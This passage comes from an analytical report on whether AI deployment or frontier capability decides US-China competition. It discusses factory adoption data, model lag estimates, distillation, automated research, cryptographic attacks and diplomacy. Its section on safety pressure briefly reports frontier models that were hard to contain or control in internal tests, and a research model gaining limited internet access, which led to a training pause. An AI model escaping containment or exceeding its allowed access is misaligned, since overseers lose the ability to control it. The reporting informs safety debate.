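| Average world rank on innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–2021 |
| Cloud adoption by firms | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% | 2018 |

These figures are too old to be strong evidence about 2026. In the same testimony, Ding said Chinese language models were years behind their international competitors. That gap has since shrunk a great deal, and the diffusion gap may have shrunk too. In the 2025 discussion, however, he still described the United States as well positioned to win the AI diffusion race, and warned it against turning away Chinese students who add to its supply of AI engineers.

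Cloud computing is probably the most important item in the table, because companies that use it can add AI more easily. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory census survey of about 28,500 American factories and found that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021. AI use was correlated with the use of cloud computing and predictive analytics, and much less with the use of older on-premises computer systems.

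A Chinese factory can partly avoid the shortage of cloud services by running an open-weight model on its own server, as the manufacturing plan encourages. It then needs skilled people to maintain the server and notice when the model starts to make mistakes, and they are also in short supply. Large state firms can hire them more easily than a textile mill with 60 workers can.

Ding's theory therefore supports the view that deployment matters, but not that Beijing is better at it. He suspects that decentralized systems may be better at building broad skills because they respond faster when employers need new ones. Even this doesn't clearly count against China, because its local governments have a lot of freedom to experiment.

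### Whether a somewhat weaker model is good enough

At the start of 2026, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on a broad index at a quarter of the price. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, while GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Chinese users pay low prices partly because the government subsidizes their access to models.

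Much industrial work doesn't need a general model. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of an AI agent's subtasks at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost, leaving only occasional hard reasoning to a large model. Their position paper doesn't measure what companies do, but its argument fits cases reported from factories, where a camera system only has to recognize defects in one company's products. The lower cost also matters to buyers, since about 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

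A small difference in accuracy can matter much more in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps and one error spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish the job about 82 percent of the time, but at 97 percent accuracy per step, that falls to about 54 percent. A company might trust the first model with occasional checks and decide the second isn't worth using.

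This premise is harder to apply to robots, because even the best models may not be good enough for them. Chen says that models are the main constraint on humanoid robots in factories. A robot on a production line must judge distances, anticipate moving objects and avoid hazards in real time, and models trained on text are poor at this. Chen thinks diffusion is the end game, but he concedes that frontier models are "arguably the most important upstream variable".

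Chen replies that a better model would not put robots to work by itself. He notes that Tesla had very advanced self-driving software but needed years of factory work and supplier development to turn its technology into competitive mass-produced cars. Companies can also use a better model only for difficult tasks, as some already do. This works well for a South Korean or German company, but a Chinese company can't count on access to the best American models, so it has more to lose if the difficult tasks turn out to be the valuable ones.

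### What the Chinese state can speed up

The Chinese government has several ways to speed up AI adoption, and they reinforce each other. As American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains, provinces that want money from national funds usually have to commit some of their own. Local officials then need that spending to produce results, since they win promotion through visible achievements in office. When one city's policy seems to work, officials elsewhere copy it.

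Chinese local governments issue compute vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing time to train models. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open-source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers and heavy industry can use, so its incentives favor application.

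The state can also create a supplier. Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into local supply chains, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid in June 2025 and its thousandth in December. This growth in output is impressive, but it does not yet prove that the robots are being used.

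The same incentives produce waste. Luong reports that data centers in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, even though the local governments had offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* adds that some local governments built centers unsuited to current work, and that subsidies paid for duplicate projects and weak companies. Centers can be idle during a national chip shortage if their chips are too old or too far from the people who need them.

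Price competition has already hurt profits in other Chinese industries. About 80 percent of the competition for state support is local, CSIS reports, and it pushes profits down. Total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. State support is also unpredictable. 34 percent of industries receive it for only one year, and about a quarter receive it for more than a decade. Investors who can't tell how long an industry's support will last demand a higher return. Chen sees the same price competition starting among makers of humanoid robots, several of which have already produced more than 1,000 units.

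Defenders of the system say that it could not move as fast without the waste. Policy Circle argues that China's advantage lies in tolerating costly experiments until a few reach a large scale. Price wars also help diffusion directly, because a factory owner pays less for robots when five robot makers undercut each other. This argument holds as long as the robot makers can still afford to develop better robots.

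Wide use of AI in Chinese factories may not make the country as a whole much richer. A battery maker that uses AI to cut its costs by 3 percent, and then cuts its prices by the same amount to keep up with a competitor, has passed the whole gain to its customers. If many of those customers are abroad, Chinese factories could lead the world in using AI while much of the benefit went to foreign car buyers. China might still gain market share and political influence, but it would not get richer in the way the first premise describes.

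In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment worries more about the plan succeeding too well than about local governments running short of money, because fast adoption could remove graduate jobs before the education system adjusts. According to Chen, local officials might not react in time because many workers in the leading AI cities are migrants without local household registration, for whom officials have no formal political responsibility.

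### Use that exists mainly on paper

Adoption can also be real but too shallow to matter. Survey figures from the research arm of the Chinese technology publication 36Kr show that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large language models or AI agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, as Kim Hyun-min (2026) reported in *중 산업용 AI 시장 2030년 3000억위안 돌파 전망* ("China's industrial AI market expected to pass 300 billion yuan by 2030"). But companies rarely rebuild their production around a new technology within a year, so most of the new users have probably only added a chatbot or started a trial.

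Officials who have to show results before their next promotion have little reason to check whether factories use the AI software they install. They can count a factory as an AI user on the day of installation, even if nobody opens the software a month later. In the Asia Policy discussion, the historian Victor Seow asks by whose measures a technology counts as successfully adopted, and warns that large technical systems are prone to overstatement. This does not prove that Chinese officials have inflated their figures, but it does mean that meeting a target is weak evidence of economic gain.

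Supporters of the argument reply that shallow use can lead to deeper use. A foreman who finds a chatbot useful for reading manuals may ask for a tool that schedules maintenance. This seems plausible, but testing it would require surveying the same factories again a few years later to see how many had moved on to deeper uses.

### The two loops

Luong's paper is about the fourth premise and describes two feedback loops, the first of which is digital. A Chinese developer publishes an open-weight model, other developers adapt it, and their improvements become a starting point for the next model. DeepSeek, for instance, used Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a smaller version of its R1 model. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to write video captions, and in late 2025 that version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By the end of that year,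 developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen.

The second loop is physical, and it works like this in a factory:

1. A manufacturer takes an open model and trains it further on pictures from its own production line.
2. The model inspects parts and records what it finds.
3. The manufacturer uses these records to correct the model's mistakes.
4. The better model can take on harder jobs, which produce more detailed records.

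Small models connect the loops, because the digital loop supplies them and the physical loop uses them. Luong concludes that American export controls affect only part of this system. They restrict the advanced chips developers need to train frontier models, but a small inspection model needs much less computing power. China also has more factories to collect data from than any other country.

The digital loop is easier for rivals to share. Anyone can download Qwen, including an American company that wants to use it to inspect its own parts. Meta's open Llama models likewise helped Chinese laboratories, and partly for that reason Meta reportedly planned to keep its next main model closed. Open models may therefore speed up AI everywhere without giving China a lasting lead.

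The physical loop is incomplete when a factory runs a downloaded model on its own server, because the model's developer receives no data from it. The factory's model improves, but its data doesn't help improve the next version of Qwen unless the factory agrees to share its records. A company that sells access to a closed model over the internet can more easily learn from its customers, if its contracts allow this. American companies had far more online use at the end of 2025, when ChatGPT received about 5.7 billion visits in a month and DeepSeek received 451 million.

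Chinese developers say good data is hard to get. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in the People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. The 36Kr researchers also name data quality as an obstacle to industrial AI, along with reliability, initial cost and a lack of skilled staff. Many records probably don't exist. For example, a plant that has never measured the vibration of its motors can't train a model to predict when they will fail. Records from a steel furnace also won't help a company that makes capacitors.

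Beijing is trying to close the gap. Accounting rules issued in 2023 let companies record some data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to organize it. A national platform for registering public data followed in 2025. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) reports that robot makers such as AgiBot and Fourier have released training data for others to use, and that provinces are funding companies whose AI learns from human workers on factory floors.

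Company structure may help more than any of these measures. More than half of the Chinese AI developers in RAND's study belong to diversified groups, and a group that owns both the factory and the AI developer doesn't need a data market to connect them. The loop is therefore most believable inside large companies and for robots, which need many of the same skills for different users, and much less convincing for Chinese manufacturing in general.

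### What adopters have gained so far

The best evidence on AI in factories comes from the United States, and it shows initial productivity losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined census surveys covering 2017 and 2021 with nearly a decade of records on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Productivity was 1.33 percent lower where AI use was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for many other differences between plants.

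A second method, designed to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44 percent. That figure applies only to marginal adopters, whose decision depended on whether they had people with the right skills, and the researchers don't treat it as typical. It may still be the more relevant figure for China, because a factory that installs AI because of a voucher or a ministry's target probably resembles a hesitant American adopter more than an enthusiastic one.

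Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods waiting between production steps, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, partly because they tended to abandon management routines that had worked well, such as careful tracking of production. This explained about half of their productivity loss.

Businesses that got through this period generally grew faster. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Plants that didn't use AI also did better when another plant in the same company used it. But the growth figures leave out businesses that closed, and the data can't show when an average adopter recovers its losses. The surveys also predate the spread of generative AI, which may be easier to install than the older industrial systems.

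If Chinese factories follow the same pattern, a national campaign would put many of them through the difficult period at once. Beijing wants the central state firms to go first. They can afford the losses, but many are large, established businesses of the kind that struggled in the American data. Neither a slump in Chinese productivity around 2027 nor high adoption in the same year would be enough to establish whether AI Plus had worked.

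McKinsey's survey covers newer technology and many kinds of company. It had 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. Of those who used AI at work, 80 percent said it made them more productive, but only 37 percent of all respondents said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more companies were using AI widely. About 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Their companies were more likely to redesign work around AI than to add it to existing routines, which fits what McElheran and her colleagues found in factories.

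Measured gains from Chinese factories are scarce. Luong gives one case, a plant in Guangdong whose high-definition cameras send pictures over a 5G network to an AI inspection system. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, and the plant saves more than 1 million yuan a year, or about $140,000. That would be 5 percent of revenue for a company at the 20-million-yuan threshold in the official statistics, but a negligible share for a large electronics plant. The Guangdong plant is also unlikely to be average, since researchers mention it as a success.

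### How far wider use can offset a weaker model

A simple formula shows what the argument requires:

gain = share of firms using AI × share of their costs affected × saving on those costs

The result is the fall in total costs across all firms, assuming that firms that use a model are about the same size as firms that don't. In the first row of the table, 30 percent of firms use a strong model on a fifth of their costs and save 10 percent of those costs. The 10 percent is somewhat generous, since most of the savings McKinsey's respondents reported for particular business functions were 10 percent or less. The other figures are invented.

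| Case | Firms using AI | Costs affected | Saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.60% |
| Weaker model, slightly wider use | 37% | 20% | 7% | 0.52% |
| Weaker model, twice the use | 60% | 20% | 7% | 0.84% |
| Weaker model, twice the use but shallow | 60% | 5% | 7% | 0.21% |
| Stronger model that can do more kinds of work | 30% | 40% | 10% | 1.20% |

A country whose model saves 7 percent instead of 10 needs about 43 percent of its firms to use AI to match the first row. Doubling use is more than enough, but the second row's lead of 37 percent to 30 is too small. That lead is proportionally about as large as China's lead over the United States in MHP's survey of manufacturers (71 percent to 57). A lead of that size could offset a saving about a fifth smaller, but not one 30 percent smaller.

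How deeply firms use AI matters as much as how many use it. In the fourth row, twice as many firms use AI, but only on a twentieth of their costs, and the country gains about a third as much as the one with the stronger model. A policy that rewards officials for the number of adopters risks this outcome.

The last row is the most serious problem for the argument. A better model may do the same work more cheaply, but it may also do work that the weaker one can't. If the better model doubles the share of costs that AI affects, the country with the weaker model needs 86 percent of its firms to use AI to keep up. If the better model also raises the saving to 15 percent, the country with the weaker model can't keep up even if all its firms use AI.

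The formula leaves out time. The saving may be negative in the first years, as it was for many American factories, and wide use then multiplies the loss. The formula also leaves out what firms learn. If the physical loop works, the weaker model's 7 percent should rise with use, and a country that started early with that model could catch up. A rise from 7 to 10 percent would bring the third row to 1.2 percent, matching the last row.

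## The argument that the most capable models decide the competition

If the best models can do valuable work that cheaper ones can't, a country may be unable to make up for weaker models by using them more widely. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect AI to develop this way. VandeHei sums up the American view as "the nation first to true super-intelligence wins everything". In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) argues that even without superintelligence, superhuman programmers would give whoever controlled them an enormous strategic advantage.

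The argument has four premises:

1. American developers have the most capable models.
2. Their lead can grow, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. Rivals cannot copy the best models quickly.
4. Greater capability turns into economic and military advantage.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months.

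The choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one public mathematics contest, but on hacking challenges DeepSeek V4 scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. DeepSeek V4 also trailed on two tests that were not public, scoring 44 percent against 78 for rewriting software in another programming language and 46 against 79 for abstract puzzles. Based on CAISI's overall scores, GPT-5.5 would complete about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of completing.

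CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to lead in AI, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the results.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the question of how far Chinese models trail American ones. scaling01 found that it was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems. scaling01 also found that it was about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a model's general ability from many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

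These figures compare Chinese models with earlier American models that had the same score. scaling01 tried to estimate how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's choice of tests | About 2 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
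| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 2.9 on the longer trend | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 on the longer trend | scaling01 |
| Chinese models since 2023, Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | About 11 months, to March 2027 (projected) | scaling01 |

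Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models, according to Caixin Global (2026). This gap is measured in test scores rather than time, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability when the best models are close to full marks.

Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and American laboratories now have much stronger unreleased models. A reasonable estimate is that public Chinese models trail public American ones by about half a year in general capability, less in everyday coding and more in hacking. They probably trail the models American laboratories use internally by more, but outsiders can't measure that gap.

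### Whether automated AI research will widen the lead

A laboratory whose model can write code, run experiments and interpret the results will finish its next model sooner, and can then use that model to develop the one after. A rival six months behind can do the same, but with a weaker model at every stage, so it may fall further behind even if its staff are just as good.

The best public evidence that AI is becoming capable of such work comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about one hour in March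 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

At that pace, if the leading model can manage 27-hour tasks, a developer six months behind would have one that manages tasks of about eight and a half hours, less than a third as long. If automated research halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the same lag would leave the developer with a model that manages tasks of under three hours. The capability gap can therefore grow quickly even if the lag in months stays the same.

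The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects research to speed up soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

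These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had just moved his median date for fully automated coding, a less demanding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Large revisions are a reason to treat any single date with caution, though these have all been toward earlier dates, which METR's measurements also support.

Capability scores so far show only a hint of acceleration. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January. If closed models gained those 8 points in four months, they improved at about 1.7 times the usual rate. Both figures are averages over a small number of models,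 so this is weak evidence.

scaling01's trend lines don't yet show a runaway lead either. China's Zhipu was gaining 16 points a year in July, slightly more than OpenAI. Anthropic was gaining 18, or 25 with Mythos Preview included. On these trends Chinese models never catch up, but most of the divergence comes from one American company.

Automated research also needs chips, both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments, so China's shortage of compute strengthens this premise. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. If the rules work, they could widen the research gap more than another ban on chip sales would.

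The main doubt is which parts of research AI can take over. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Researchers can quickly measure whether a program runs faster, but they can't judge a new research direction until much later. If people still have to choose the directions, faster coding will speed up research by less than METR's figures suggest.

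### How rivals catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers. Either method costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

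Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute and data. It lists distillation as one possible cause. Other possible causes are that following is easier than leading, and that developers can train for the popular skills the index measures. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much each contributes.

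Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, thinks Americans exaggerate the role of copying. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he points out that nearly all laboratories distill models, including each other's, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. The publication figure is good evidence that Chinese laboratories can do original work, but it doesn't show how much of a particular model's ability came from training on the outputs of another laboratory's model.

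Distillation can narrow a gap, but it is a poor way to take the lead because the follower needs a better model to learn from. The leader can also withhold its best model. If Anthropic uses its strongest model only for internal research, a Chinese laboratory can't train on its outputs. Withholding a model protects the lead, but the company gives up the income from selling access to it, and a company with investors to satisfy may not want to do that for long.

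Open-weight models spread abilities even faster. Edwards and Emberson found that they lag the frontier by four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. A company or foreign government still doesn't have to wait long for a model close to the frontier.

It doesn't have to pay much, either. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question. That 750-fold drop was much faster than the average.

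A country half a year behind can therefore match the best performance of six months ago at under a third of its original cost, if its costs fall at the average rate. This gives a bank that wants to summarize loan applications a strong reason to ignore the most capable models. But American developers' costs fall too, and a cheap older model doesn't help with tasks that only the newest models can do.

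### What a lead has bought in cryptography

The clearest case of strategic value in 2026 is cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and that finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

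Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. But if an intelligence service found a similar flaw in a system that a rival government used, it could keep the flaw secret and forge signatures until the rival noticed, and a lead of a few months would be enough to do this.

In September, engineers at two American companies used AI agents to break the public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which test how large an encryption key an attacker can break. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. Cognition's Eric Lu reached 862 bits, and 16 days later Anthropic's Stephen Weis reached 896. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents had adapted existing open-source software, so engineers in other countries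 could presumably do the same.

The US government treats some of this work as sensitive. In early December, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

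The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes a slowdown and argues for careful disclosure, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, the best use of a lead is to repair one's own systems before a rival finds the same flaw. That advantage is real, but more temporary than the argument's supporters usually assume.

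### Whether there is a finish line

Graylin's main objection is that AI development has no point at which one side has won. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and he expects competitors to reproduce AGI as well. He also cites the model Mythos, which led in cybersecurity until GPT-5.5 matched it soon afterward.

These examples weaken the argument less than they appear to. OpenAI made GPT-5.5, so its success shows one American company catching another. CAISI found that the best Chinese model it had tested was far behind GPT-5.5 at hacking. Four years would also be a very long lead in AI. The argument from self-accelerating research requires only a period in which the leader improves faster than its rivals can, not a finish line.

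Graylin is more persuasive about military use. A model may need more than 12 months to get the accreditation that the US military requires for classified work. He cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, for operations against Iran. A country with an eight-month lead and a 12-month approval process can end up using weaker models than a rival that approves its own models at once. This objection applies less to cyber operations, where an agency could use a model to find a security weakness without building the model into a weapon or retraining soldiers.

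He also compares the competition to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch hares alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is pursuing by itself, while China collects hares such as factory automation. The United States may therefore end up with nothing. The analogy assumes that one country cannot build superintelligence alone, which is what the two sides disagree about.

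Kapoor and his colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly, but they argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. Hospitals, courts and armies have to change their procedures before a better model improves their work. This objection is compatible with the first three premises, because even a large and lasting lead could produce disappointing economic results if American institutions took ten years to use it.

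### The financial cost of betting on the frontier

A strategy that depends on a few companies' spending also depends on their investors. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

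Money was still available two weeks after the fall, when Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Falling costs make the bet riskier. If prices fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates costs are falling, a developer has to sell 13 times as much of the same capability a year later to earn the same revenue. Otherwise it has to invest again to build a better model that customers will pay more for. A long fall in share prices would make that investment harder to finance and could shrink the American lead within a year or two, even if Chinese developers didn't speed up.

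A company that only uses AI is less exposed to a crash. If a laboratory cuts its training budget, a hospital can keep running the model it already has. The chips would also remain, and their new owners might rent them out cheaply, which would help deployment even as development of the most capable models slowed. South Korea could lose more because it exports memory chips.

### Pressure to move before safeguards are ready

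A developer that believes whoever reaches superintelligence first wins everything has a strong reason not to stop for safety problems. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

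Anthropic told Axios that keeping such models inside the company doesn't make them safe. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

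An eleven-day pause would use up about 6 percent of a six-month lead, so fear of China alone is a weak reason to refuse a short pause. Competition among American laboratories is much closer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only 30 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so a laboratory that stops for a month may fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. Graylin notes that the loudest supporters of the decisive-advantage argument are the laboratories and their investors, who have a commercial interest in light regulation.

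An agreement among the laboratories could reduce that pressure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each limit rising only when developers show adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

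Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

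Government rules could also limit the pace of frontier AI development in the United States. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for such rules in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. But if Chinese developers are six months behind and keep going, they will reach any purely American limit about six months after American developers do. Washington would then have to choose between lifting the limit and giving up the lead. Restraint for longer than that would require some arrangement with China.

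### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

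At the September summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, which was not specifically about AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

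The two governments used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts.

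Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. A nuclear launch is easy to recognize, but Berkowitz found it unclear which AI incidents would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments' public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to tell its main rival that one of its laboratories had lost control of a model.

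Neither government accepted any limit on training or capability. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be useful even between rivals, because a test for dangerous behavior doesn't reveal how to build a better model.

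After the meeting, Bessent reported another agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

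The wider relationship also remains tense. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, noted new friction over American chip restrictions and a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their agreements so far might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but they give neither country's laboratories a reason to slow down.

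### When capability beats deployment

The value of a lead in AI depends largely on whether a country can use a new ability before its rival gets the same one. A six-month lead is more than enough for finding a flaw in an enemy's encryption, which can take days, but reorganizing a steelworks around AI can take years. By then the rival has a similar model at a fraction of the original price, and the country whose factories adapt faster gains more.

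The capability argument is therefore strongest if automated research works well. A laboratory is already organized to use its own models, so it doesn't have to persuade a plant manager or wait for a hospital to change its procedures. If models six months behind the leader's can soon handle only a tenth as much work at a time, using them widely is unlikely to make up the difference. For the gap to grow that large, AI has to become good at choosing research directions as well as carrying them out, and the leader has to keep its best models away from competitors.

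It also wins if cheaper models can't do the most valuable work, which was the hardest case to offset in the illustrative calculation of gains from AI. Designing new drugs or materials may be beyond cheaper models, but small specialized models already check capacitors well.

Deployment decides the competition if models keep improving at roughly the present pace and China's lag stays near half a year. American companies would then have better products for a few months at a time, but most of the economy would use capabilities that both countries had. Deployment would also decide the competition if American laboratories judged their best models too dangerous to sell. Their customers would have to use weaker models, closer to what Chinese developers offer, although the laboratories might still be pulling ahead in their own research.

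Physical production could limit the benefit of even a very large American lead in AI. A superhuman model might design better drones, but building a million of them would still take factories and robots, and China has more of both. VandeHei argues that if China caught up in AI and chips, it would be better placed to use the technology immediately. The United States would therefore need its lead to last long enough to expand its own industry or to find advantages that don't depend on factories, such as those in cyber operations.

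scaling01's projection offers an early test. If Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's score well before March 2027, copying and cheaper training are probably offsetting the American advantage in research. If they are still far short of it by the middle of that year, the belief that the lead can grow will be much easier to defend.

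## Competition for users in other countries

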